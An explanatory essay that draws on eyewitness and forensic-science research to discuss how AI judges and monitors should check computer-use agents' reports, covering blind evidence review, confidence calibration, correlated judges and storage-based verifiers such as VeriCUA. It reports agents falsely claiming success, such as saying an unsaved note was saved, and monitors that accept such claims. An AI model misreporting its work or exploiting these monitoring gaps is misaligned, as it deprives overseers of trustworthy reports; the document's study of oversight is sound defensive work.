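In a double-blind lineup, the officer in charge doesn't know which person is the suspect and so can't hint at the answer. In *Eyewitness Identification*, Kovera describes her 2009 research with Greathouse, which suggested that blind administration matters most when other parts of the procedure are poor, such as when the instructions are biased. Neither the officers nor the witnesses were aware of the officers' influence. Officers who know which person is the suspect are also more likely to treat a hesitant remark as an identification if it is about the suspect than if it is about someone else in the lineup, according to an abstract published by the Association for Psychological Science.

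For a monitor, the equivalent is to hide the expected answer from whichever model selects or describes the evidence. EVIDENT's extraction step does this. The same idea could help when a VLM reviews alerts from a camera system's gun detector. The system could show the VLM each flagged clip without the detector's label, mixed in with clips that raised no alert, and ask it to describe what each person is holding. Nobody appears to have tested this.

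Sequential unmasking controls the order in which a forensic examiner receives information. Examiners start with the evidence, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene, and record what they see before they look at the suspect's print or learn about the case. *Biased and Biasing* explains that the FBI moved towards this order partly because it had mistakenly matched a fingerprint in the Mayfield case. Investigators found that the examiners in that case had reasoned backwards from the suspect's print.

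*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study that shows why the order matters. Researchers asked fingerprint examiners to look again at prints they had already judged, but first led them to believe that the suspect had either confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. Confirmation bias affects other forensic work too. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found it in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

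Some forensic scientists reply that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarises Bill Thompson's mathematical analysis of this argument. The analysis shows that irrelevant information can lower an examiner's threshold for declaring a match (the "criterion" in signal detection terms), which can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

An agent's record contains relevant and irrelevant context. The list of clicks and typed words is relevant evidence of what the agent did. A statement such as "I have completed the task" is closer to irrelevant context because, even if true, it gives the monitor no information about what is in the screenshots.

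However, leaving out everything the agent says doesn't work when the user asked for information, because the agent's answer is what must be judged. A judge that never sees the answer, such as WebJudge, can't detect that the agent reached the right page but reported the wrong figure. One way around this is sequential unmasking, in which the judge sees the answer only after recording the evidence.

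The Universal Verifier follows this order only in part. It writes the criteria before seeing the run, as a forensic scientist might recommend, but it scores the agent's text first and then uses the screenshots to update those scores. Rosset and colleagues did not test the reverse order.

The best order isn't always clear either. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the interview first, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some preferred the recording because it was the original evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. But very few would start with the suspect's statement, the closest equivalent to an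 agent's claim of success.

### One run in two orders

Another run from EVIDENT shows what the order could change. The user worked in finance, had no technical background and wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate from the course website Coursera. The agent waited on the home page for two steps without searching or opening a course. It then recommended the Google Data Analytics Professional Certificate and explained what the course teaches and why it would suit a beginner. The home page showed the course's title, its provider and the words "Professional Certificate", but nothing about its level or content.

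The table shows how a judge might handle this run in each order. It is an illustration, since none of these studies compared the two orders.

| | Agent's claim first | Agent's claim last |
|---|---|---|
| First input | The user's request and the agent's recommendation | The user's request, the criteria and the screenshots |
| What the judge does | Learns that the course is for beginners and teaches spreadsheets and SQL | Records the title, the provider and the certificate, and writes "not shown" for level and content |
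| Second input | The screenshots | The agent's recommendation |
| What the judge does | Finds the same course on the home page and takes this as confirmation | Looks for recorded evidence for each claim and finds none for "beginner-friendly" |
| Verdict | Success | The agent did not check the user's main requirement |

The course could be suitable for beginners, so the recommendation may well be good advice. The second verdict means only that the agent didn't find this out from the website. Whether the agent used the website matters more for a price or a departure time, which may have changed since the agent's model was trained.

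The operator needs two calls, and the first must not contain the claim. Moving the claim to the end of a single prompt wouldn't achieve the same thing, because the model reads the whole prompt before it answers. Ordinary code should save the first answer before the second call, so that anyone can check later whether the model changed its description to fit the claim.

Having the judge model record the evidence before it considers the claims is the better order, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. In EVIDENT's analysis of the Coursera run, the judge model followed this order and still accepted the course's title as proof that the description covered data analytics. Nam and colleagues corrected this by hand.

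The first call can also miss a detail that seems unimportant until the judge reads the claim, such as the slim legs in the furniture photo. The second call should therefore be able to return to the screenshots. If it finds something new, it should leave the first description unchanged and add a separate entry to the record that names the screenshot. A reviewer can then give extra attention to verdicts that depend on details the judge found only after reading the agent's claim, since the claim may have influenced what it found.

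## How far to believe the monitor's confidence

If a monitor's confidence showed which verdicts were doubtful, an operator who can't check them all by hand could check only those. A monitor might report "success, 95% confident" for one run and "success, 60% confident" for another, but testing is needed to tell whether the first verdict is more likely to be right. Psychologists have studied the same question in eyewitnesses for decades.

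### The confidence-accuracy curve

Experiments in the 1970s mostly found a correlation of 0 to 0.2 between how confident witnesses were and whether they were right. A 1995 review found a correlation of 0.41 for witnesses who picked someone from the lineup, but many courts kept to the older view. New Jersey's jury instructions, for example, call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

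Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that a correlation answers the wrong question. A jury needs to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right about a suspect. The confidence-accuracy curve plots exactly that. For each level of confidence c,

accuracy(c) = G<sub>c</sub> / (G<sub>c</sub> + I<sub>c</sub>)

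where G<sub>c</sub> is the number of guilty suspects whom witnesses identified with that confidence, and I<sub>c</sub> is the number of innocent ones. Most experiments don't name an innocent suspect. Researchers therefore take all the picks from lineups without the culprit and divide by the number of faces.

The counts below are for lineups that showed all the faces at once, in the laboratory study of viewing distance that Wixted and Mickes reanalysed. The last column is calculated from the counts.

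| Stated confidence | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified (estimate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 262 | 65 | 80% |
| 70–80% | 219 | 20 | 92% |
| 90–100% | 414 | 9 | 98% |

Across 15 experiments, Wixted and Wells found that witnesses' average accuracy was 63.7% at the lowest level of confidence and 97.1% at the highest. Accuracy can rise this steeply with confidence even when the correlation between the two is weak. In three older experiments with an average correlation of only 0.37, the most confident witnesses were right 97% of the time.

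These figures apply only to a witness's first lineup, and only if the police run it properly. The lineup must contain only one suspect, who doesn't stand out. The officer must not know who the suspect is, must warn that the culprit may be absent, and must record the witness's confidence immediately. One experiment broke the rule about standing out by using a lightly edited photograph of the culprit as the innocent suspect, and highly confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time. A judge faces a similar problem with the failed runs that look like finished work.

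The curve looks better than anything a monitor could achieve, partly because it leaves out witnesses who picked a filler, one of the people in the lineup whom the police already know to be innocent. At 90–100% confidence in the table above, 60 more witnesses picked a filler, and counting them as errors lowers the accuracy from 98% to 86%. A monitor's wrong guesses can't be set aside as filler picks, so 86% is the fairer comparison.

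The curve also assumes that half of the lineups contain the culprit. Wixted and Mickes estimate that only 35% did in Houston, which lowers the accuracy at every level of confidence. Accuracy would drop much more for a monitor that looks for rare events. If its confident alarms were right 97% of the time in a test where half the cases were real, they would be right about 63% of the time if one case in 20 were real.

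### Confidence after a poor view

Researchers disagree about whether to trust a witness who is highly confident but had a poor view. In the viewing-distance study, 33% of participants identified a suspect with high confidence at 10 feet. Fewer than 3% did so at 210 feet, but those few were still right 89% of the time. Wixted and Mickes think witnesses realise when their view was poor and require a stronger match before they call themselves certain.

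Another experiment found that confident witnesses were right only 63% of the time at 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes reply that this figure comes from just 19 identifications, so a few careless participants could have caused it.

In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025), Moore, Zwemer and colleagues showed a theft to 1,055 children and adults through virtual reality headsets. Participants remembered the thieves poorly whether they had seen the faces for 6 seconds or 34 (d′ between 0.14 and 0.66). Children who identified a suspect with the highest confidence were right about 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Adults almost never chose the highest confidence level, as Wixted and Mickes would predict, but by the paper's counts, all eight picks they made at that level were wrong.

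*Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) points to further exceptions. People who are bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. If a witness has already seen the suspect's photograph in a newspaper before the first lineup, even the first statement of confidence is contaminated.

The two sides also read the same court records differently. Wixted and Wells write that witnesses were initially unsure about most of the people DNA evidence later cleared. Brandon Garrett, a critic who compiled those records, reports with his co-authors that witnesses admitted to early uncertainty in only 34 of 161 trials (21%). The share rises to 57% when they include other warning signs, such as a witness who had first picked somebody else. The remaining trials generally have no record of how confident the witness was at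 first.

Both sides accept low initial confidence as a warning sign. They disagree about how much to trust a confident answer when the view was poor, which an operator with a badly lit camera also needs to know.

### What feedback does to confidence

Feedback can inflate a witness's confidence, as it did for Jennifer Thompson. She looked at a photo lineup for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." After the police encouraged her, she grew more certain, and she identified Cotton confidently at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Thompson later remembered being completely confident from the start.

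Experiments find the same effect. According to a review that Wixted and Wells cite, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises witnesses' confidence in a mistaken identification by about one standard deviation. It raises confidence in correct identifications by less, so confidence becomes a poorer guide to accuracy.

Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, tested feedback on 1,565 people, each of whom saw four lineups after watching a staged assault. After each answer, the researchers showed them a randomly assigned message that most people had given either the same answer or a different one. Because the messages were random, they carried no information. The table shows how many witnesses then reported confidence above 70%. The last row is calculated from the counts.

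| | Told that most people disagreed | Told that most people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, after identifying the culprit | 242 of 618 (39%) | 375 of 623 (60%) |
| Confident, after identifying an innocent suspect | 35 of 197 (18%) | 109 of 220 (50%) |
| Accuracy of the confident identifications | 87% | 77% |

Mistaken witnesses were nearly three times as likely to be highly confident after approval as after disagreement. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from each.

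### What a model's confidence can mean

An operator can get three kinds of confidence from a model. The easiest to get is stated confidence, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

The second is the probability of the answer token. Before a model writes YES or NO, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the operator can compare the two:

p = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

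The robot judge in VLAW, with its threshold of 0.8, used this kind. Many commercial interfaces don't provide it.

The third kind is agreement across repeated runs. The operator sends the same request ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how many answers are YES.

If a model answers immediately, the last two, token probability and agreement across runs, should be similar, because sampling picks YES about as often as its token probability predicts. They can differ when the model reasons first, because the reasoning has often determined the verdict before the model writes it. The token probability may then be close to 100% in every run, even if three runs in ten reach the opposite verdict. All three kinds of confidence can be high for a wrong answer, since a model may misread the same small text every time.

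There is no general rule for choosing between a model's stated and internal confidence, so an operator with access to both should test both. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two in two small models, using the same answers to the same degraded images. It concludes that internal confidence reveals errors that stated confidence does not. But it also cites a 2023 study of text models in which stated confidence could be better calibrated than internal confidence after training on human feedback.

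Stated confidence may also depend little on the reasoning before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of what Qwen3-VL-8B wrote before it rated its confidence from 0 to 10. In about 64% to 73% of cases, the ratings for visual perception hardly changed (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.1, where 0 means identical distributions). The figure was 70% to 79% for a version trained with *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that teaches a model to rate its perception and its reasoning separately.

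When a monitor gives a careful explanation and then rates its confidence "9 out of 10", an operator can't assume the explanation produced the rating. A rating that doesn't depend on the reasoning may still be useful, since it might reflect how difficult the question looks.

### Calibration error on ten verdicts

A monitor is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it falls short. The operator groups verdicts with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

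ECE = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>k</sub> − confidence<sub>k</sub>|

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of verdicts in group k and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, of which seven are right:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13 points | 4.0 |
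| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 13.5 percentage points, and the judge is overconfident at every confidence level. Ten verdicts are far too few for a reliable estimate, since one more mistake in the highest-confidence group would raise the ECE to 23.5 points.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't mean the confidence figures are useful. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but nobody can use its figures to find the wrong verdicts. Overconfidence is easier to fix. If a judge's verdicts at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time on a large enough sample, a program can replace 95% with 80%. No such adjustment can separate right verdicts from wrong ones that have the same figures.

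### Blurred, missing and misleading images

Witnesses in the viewing-distance study claimed certainty much less often when their view was poor. Models don't seem to adjust their confidence as well. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* describes earlier research in which calibration error grew as images became more corrupted, and the models remained overconfident throughout. Calibration was better when models refused to answer more often.

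So the 89% accuracy at 210 feet offers little reassurance to someone with a blurry camera, because it depended on almost everyone with a poor view declining to claim certainty. Many models described a picture without expressing any doubt even in the extreme case, when the image was missing.

Sometimes the image is clear and the model is confidently wrong about it. *VL-Calibration* reports a manual review of 1,000 answers to find the causes of high-confidence errors. The main cause was visual hallucination, in which the model relied on details that were absent or misperceived. In other cases, its expectations overrode what the image showed. The cut-off for "high" confidence was only 0.40, so some of these answers were not very confident. A monitor most needs to flag its confident errors, and a low confidence score won't identify them.

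An operator can partly compensate by measuring image quality without the model. Ordinary code can detect a dark or blurred frame and send it to a person, whatever the model's stated confidence.

### Abstaining below a threshold

In selective answering, the monitor rules only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, usually so that a person can decide. For the ten verdicts above, the options are:

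| Minimum confidence | Share answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 80% | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 95% | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |

A risk-coverage curve plots the monitor's error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it answers. If its confidence is informative, the error rate falls quickly as it answers fewer cases. If the curve is flat, the monitor is as likely to abstain when its verdict would be right as when it would be wrong, so the operator has to arrange human reviews without getting more reliable answers from the monitor. VeriCUA's accuracy of 95.1% on the 82% of cases it decided is one point on such a curve.

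The curve for this invented judge falls slowly. Raising the threshold to 95% sends five of the ten cases to a person and removes two of the three errors, but the judge was already right on three of those five. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm an error does.

The confidence threshold can differ for the two answers. Someone worried about false acceptances could require 95% confidence for "success" but only 70% for "failure". Each answer also needs its own calibration check. In eyewitness research, confidence predicts accuracy much less well for witnesses who reject the lineup than for those who pick someone. A monitor's confidence that nothing happened might likewise be less informative than its confidence in an alarm.

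### When the average hides the errors

Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 runs, of which 950 are routine searches and 50 are payments, and states 95% confidence every time.

| Task | Runs | Stated confidence | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 950 | 95% | 930 (98%) |
| Payments | 50 | 95% | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 950 (95%) |

The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet the judge is wrong about most payments. A 90% confidence threshold would not catch any of these errors, because the judge is as confident about payments as about searches.

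Human witnesses show a milder version of this. In *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026) found that White participants' confidence matched their accuracy better for White faces than for Asian faces at most confidence levels. Averaging over both groups of faces would have hidden the difference. The lineups may explain part of it, since those with Asian faces had fewer plausible alternatives.

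The remedy is to measure calibration separately for each important group of cases, such as payments, long runs or night-time footage. The operator must be able to tell which group a case belongs to before knowing whether the verdict is right. Grouping by whether the run actually failed would be misleading, because every mistaken "success" verdict would be in the failed group, making even a perfectly calibrated monitor look overconfident there.

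### Recording the first answer

As with eyewitnesses, the operator should record the monitor's confidence with its first answer, before any challenge or feedback. A program can save the verdict, the confidence and the screenshots before anyone sends the monitor another message.

A monitor can get feedback from a user who asks "Are you sure?", an agent that disputes a verdict that it failed, or software that passes on another judge's decision. Asking afterwards "How confident were you?" doesn't recover the original figure, because the model reads the whole conversation, including the feedback, before it replies. But an operator can start a new conversation and get an answer that the feedback hasn't influenced.

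Challenging a model can change what it says. In Liu and colleagues' study of flawed questions, the largest Qwen2.5-VL model usually acknowledged a mistake when asked about one after answering. The study doesn't show how a challenge affects a model's confidence, or how often it would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Most of a good judge's verdicts are right, so challenging them has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. If a judge gets 82 of 100 verdicts right, and challenges reverse half of the wrong verdicts but only a tenth of the right ones, they correct nine errors and introduce about eight.

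An operator can use Bell and colleagues' design to test how a particular monitor responds to feedback. The operator takes runs with known outcomes, records the monitor's first verdict and confidence for each, then sends it a randomly chosen message of approval or doubt. If doubt reverses right and wrong verdicts equally often, or approval raises confidence in both by the same amount, the monitor's second answer adds no information about the run.

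## How to check a report against other evidence

Asking a monitor whether it is sure gives the operator no new evidence about the run. A second check is useful only if it can be right when the monitor is wrong, which depends on how much the two have in common. The table lists five checks, roughly from least to most independent.

| Check | What it shares with the original verdict | What it can reveal |
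|---|---|---|
| A closer crop of the same image | The model and the screenshot | Details that were too small to read |
| Another run of the same model | The model, the screenshot and the prompt | Random errors |
| Another model | The screenshot, the prompt and many learned expectations | Errors peculiar to one model |
| The application's stored state | Very little | Effects that the screen doesn't show |
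| A person | Usually the screenshots | Errors that models have in common |

Trying a closer crop is usually better than rerunning the model on the same image. Both depend on the original model and screenshot, but the crop gives the model more detail. Reruns help little. *VeriCUA* reports that running a single-call judge ten times raised its accuracy on OSReward from 82.2% to 83.5%, and on the hard runs from 57.4% to 58.5%.

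### Why a second model adds less than expected

Suppose two monitors each accept 10% of failed runs, and an operator accepts a run only if both of them do. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the failed runs. If p is each monitor's error rate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If each monitor wrongly accepts 10% of failed runs (p = 0.10) and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both will accept the same failed run 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.045). Out of 1,000 failed runs, a single monitor would accept 100, two independent monitors would both accept 10, and two correlated monitors would both accept 55. Adding a correlated monitor therefore prevents 45 false acceptances, half as many as adding an independent one.

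A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for VLMs. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 of them on ordinary questions about images. The average correlation was 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families, so switching to another family helps only a little. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the image.

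For larger panels, a standard formula estimates how many independent monitors n correlated ones are worth:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two monitors with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent monitors. The operator can add any number of monitors with the same correlation, but the total will stay below 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is two.

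Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge pairs of text answers. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. (The formula measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.)

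Mixing weak and strong models makes a panel's errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right less often (91.5% of the time) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). Adding judges that err more independently helps little if they are often wrong.

A unanimous verdict from a panel of models is better evidence than one model's verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average model was right about 68% of the time, while unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors in unanimous verdicts may be matters of opinion, since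 the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

A vote can also overrule a model that is right. In Bugaud's tests, this happened to the best single model on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, a weighted vote gained about 2.2 points on questions the best model got wrong and lost about 2.0 points on questions it got right. All 17 models together beat the best one by only 0.4 points, and voting among OSReward's top three judges gained only about one point.

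### Reading the application's stored state

If an agent reports that it changed a setting, a program can check the report by reading the setting directly instead of looking at the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested such programs on 120 runs that people had also judged. The programs matched the human verdicts on 113. A model judge that had the same checklist and could request more screenshots matched them on 95.

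However, the program has to check the right place. *VeriCUA* evaluates scripts that a model wrote for each task without first exploring the machine. In scientific software, these scripts could check the wrong location, and they accepted 21.7% of failed runs. A judge that saw only the final screenshot accepted slightly more, 24.8%.

Researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong presented VeriCUA in October 2026. After the agent's attempt ends, VeriCUA first uses a model to look through the installed applications, their folders and the layout of their databases, without changing anything. The model then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and marks each one as mandatory or optional.

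The Universal Verifier instead writes its criteria before it processes the run. Exploring first helps with unfamiliar software, but it could lead the model to write requirements that the agent has already met. To limit this risk, every mandatory requirement must come from the instruction. For example, if the model finds the folder where an app keeps its notes, it can look for evidence there, but it can't make that folder a condition of success.

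Next, the model chooses checks for each requirement. It can take a new screenshot, enlarge part of an image, read a file or query a database, and it uses each result to decide what to check next. Ordinary code runs the checks and labels the results by source, so the model can't cite a check that never ran.

The labels separate what VeriCUA observed from what the agent asserted. Observed evidence includes the contents of a file, a database entry or a screenshot taken after an action. The agent's message that it has finished is an assertion. A screenshot taken before an action also counts as an assertion about the result, because it shows only what the agent was about to do. VeriCUA can use assertions to decide where to look, but never as proof that the agent met a requirement.

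VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn the findings into a verdict. On a live machine, it needs one supporting observation of stored data to mark a requirement as met, and two separate checks that contradict the requirement to mark it as unmet. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown. The verdict is "success" if the agent met every mandatory requirement and "failure" if any is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, VeriCUA abstains.

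### A note that the agent never saved

The paper explains these rules with the task of saving a note. Suppose the note should read "Dentist, Tuesday 10:00" (the details here are invented). The agent types the text but doesn't save the note, then reports that it has saved it. The note is still open in the editor when the attempt ends.

| Evidence | Kind | Is the text right? | Did the agent save it? |
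|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's message "I saved the note" | Asserted | Not enough | Not enough |
| A new screenshot of the editor | Observed on screen | Supports | Doesn't settle it |
| The notes folder, with no new file | Observed in storage | – | Contradicts |
| The app's database, with no matching entry | Observed in storage | – | Contradicts |

The folder and the database both contradict the claim that the agent saved the note, so the verdict is "failure". A judge with only the screenshot might well accept the run, because everything on the screen is correct. If VeriCUA couldn't read the app's note storage, it would abstain.

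An old note with the same wording could cause a check like this to give the wrong result. In the Android tests, the software therefore recorded the app's storage before the agent started, and the verifier could compare it with the storage afterward.

In one of those tests, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. The other two verifiers accepted the run, although the phone's media records showed the extra clips. Across all the live tests, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports, more than either of the other verifiers.

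### Results on OSWorld

The OSWorld test covered 361 desktop tasks, of which the agent completed 160. All three verifiers used Gemini 3 Flash.

| | Judge with the final screenshot | Script written without exploring | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs accepted | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Successful runs accepted | 75.0% | 78.1% | 71.3% |
| Runs decided | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Decided runs that were right | 73.4% | 75.9% | 88.7% |

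The rate of false acceptance fell by half compared with the judge, partly because VeriCUA abstained on some failed runs. The percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Ruled "success" | Ruled "failure" | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded (160) | 114 | 4 | 42 |
| Run failed (201) | 28 | 136 | 37 |

VeriCUA's "failure" verdicts were therefore right about 97% of the time, and its "success" verdicts about 80%. It labeled 17% of the failed runs on which it gave a verdict as successes. An operator would still want another check before issuing a payment based on a "success" verdict.

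The true rate of false acceptance is probably lower, because OSWorld's own checking program had wrongly marked the run as a failure in about 18 of the 28 cases. The same mistakes presumably count against the other two verifiers.

The judge in this comparison was also weak because it was given only one screenshot and answered in one word. On recorded runs, where VeriCUA can't read the machine's files, its advantage over a better-informed judge is smaller. VeriCUA was right on 87.2% of all OSReward runs, and the benchmark's usual judge, using the same model and the last five screenshots, was right on 87.0%. The gap was wider on the hard runs (70.4% against 57.0%), but mostly because that set has a large share of failures. Balanced accuracy on the hard runs was 68.3% for VeriCUA and 65.2% for the usual judge.

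Much of the benefit seems to come from access to stored data. In the Android tests, VeriCUA could decide 45% of cases from the screen alone and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three of 41 failed runs in both conditions.

Adding a different kind of evidence also helped more than repeating the same check. On difficult Android runs, the best single pass agreed with the official result 79.1% of the time, and three passes of the same kind agreed 80.9%. Adding a pass that also examined screenshots raised agreement to 87.0%.

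VeriCUA makes tens of tool calls and model calls per run, about ten times as many as a single-call judge. A pass takes about 100 seconds and 39,000 to 51,000 tokens on a live Android system, and 345,000 to 378,000 tokens on a recorded OSReward run. The researchers recommend it for selecting training examples and assigning rewards but consider it less suitable for interactive use.

### Requiring evidence before an action

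Checking a run after it ends is too late if the agent has already paid the wrong supplier. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, propose requiring checkable evidence for what an agent claims to see before it can act.

Suppose an agent is about to click "Pay" because it has identified the invoice on the page as the right one. In this system, each type of action has a list of conditions that must be met. For a click, the button must exist at the click position, match the user's task and come from a safe source. Separate programs check these conditions against the page's code, its visible text and its accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers.

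When a program confirms a fact, it issues a certificate that records the evidence and its source. A fixed rule then determines whether to allow the action, require confirmation or block it. The agent's own description of the page never counts as evidence.

On 200 constructed tasks, the system stopped all 140 unsafe actions and let all 60 harmless tasks finish. With no failures in 140 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.7%. In a browser test with 120 tasks, it let no unsafe action through, but only 85.7% of the harmless tasks succeeded.

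Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,103 unsupported claims that mattered to an agent's next action. All of them led to unsafe actions without any defence, compared with 547 when the prompt included safety instructions and none with certificates. When GPT-5.4 was used to judge the actions, it let through 99% of the unsafe ones with a basic prompt and 79% in the best of five versions.

The system is only as reliable as the programs that issue the certificates. In tests, 15% of attempts to fool these programs initially got past the system. After four fixes, none of 1,700 attempts did, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim the system would withstand new kinds of attack. In their largest test, with 7,488 tasks, they assumed every certificate was correct, so they tested only the rule for reading certificates. They have not tried the system in full live use.

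The lists of required facts can also be incomplete. When GPT-5.4 wrote lists for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of the conditions that experts had identified. Further automated tests and an expert's review added the missing conditions.

Shared errors are a problem here too. The paper estimates the combined error rate of several programs by multiplying their individual rates. By that estimate, two programs that each wrongly confirm 5% of false facts would both confirm only 0.25%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would both confirm 2.6%. An attacker who controls the whole page might also mislead both at once. The method would also be hard to apply to cameras, because a street has no page code or accessibility tree to compare with the picture.

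### Witnesses who talk to each other

A person can catch errors that models share, but a person's judgement is easy to contaminate. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, witnesses waited in one room and discussed what they had seen, although the police had told them not to. They influenced each other's descriptions of the killer, which didn't match the man a camera had recorded.

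Psychologists call this memory conformity. In 2003 Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed the two people in each pair different videos of the same event, so each saw details the other didn't. Of those who then discussed the event, 71% later reported something they could only have learned from their partner. In another experiment, pairs disagreed about whether a crime had involved an accomplice. When one partner gave way, it was nearly always the less confident one. Some evidence also suggests that people who mention a detail first are harder to sway.

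Monitors can contaminate each other too, if software passes one monitor's verdict to the next. A human reviewer who reads a monitor's report before looking at the screenshots is like a witness who has just heard someone else's confident account. This may partly explain why annotators changed about one verdict in six after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning. A reviewer can avoid the problem by looking at the screenshots first.

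### Radiologists who looked at the AI's marks first

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI system's mistakes affect the people who review its output. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). They examined each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's marks and once without. In half of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The radiologists were told to look at the marks before the original scan.

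The table shows how often they rated an aneurysm as "certainly not present" at the places the AI had wrongly marked.

| Radiologists | Without the AI's marks | With the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false marks had a large effect on the inexperienced radiologists and none on the very experienced ones. The change in the middle group was small enough to be due to chance. The software also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and 100% with it. Kim and colleagues had first shown everyone five correct examples to build trust in the software, which may have made the false marks more persuasive.

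A person who isn't misled can still overlook errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that required applying the task's rules. So someone reviewing an agent's run also needs clear criteria for success.

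### Looking before reading

A reviewer should look at the user's request and the screenshots, and write down a verdict with a reason, before opening the monitor's report. Software can enforce this by hiding the report until the reviewer has saved a verdict. OSReward's annotators had to write down their reasons, which Sun and colleagues say discouraged snap judgements. The reviewer's decision must reach everyone who received the original alert, which didn't happen at Kenwood High School.

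Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings immediately, and the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds after seeing its findings.

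Looking at the evidence before reading the report keeps the reviewer's judgement more independent, but the reviewer may then ignore a correct report. The AI in this study was more accurate than the radiologists, so they lost accuracy by ignoring its correct reports. When the reviewer and the monitor disagree, the reviewer should go back to the screenshot or file that the monitor cites before deciding.

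Estimates of the extra time vary. Fogliato and colleagues found that diagnosing first took no longer. In Kim and colleagues' study, radiologists took about a third longer per scan without the AI's marks (179 seconds on average) than with them (136 seconds). *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on lung scans, estimates that checking the AI's marks after an unaided reading adds 78 seconds per case, though the increase could be due to chance.

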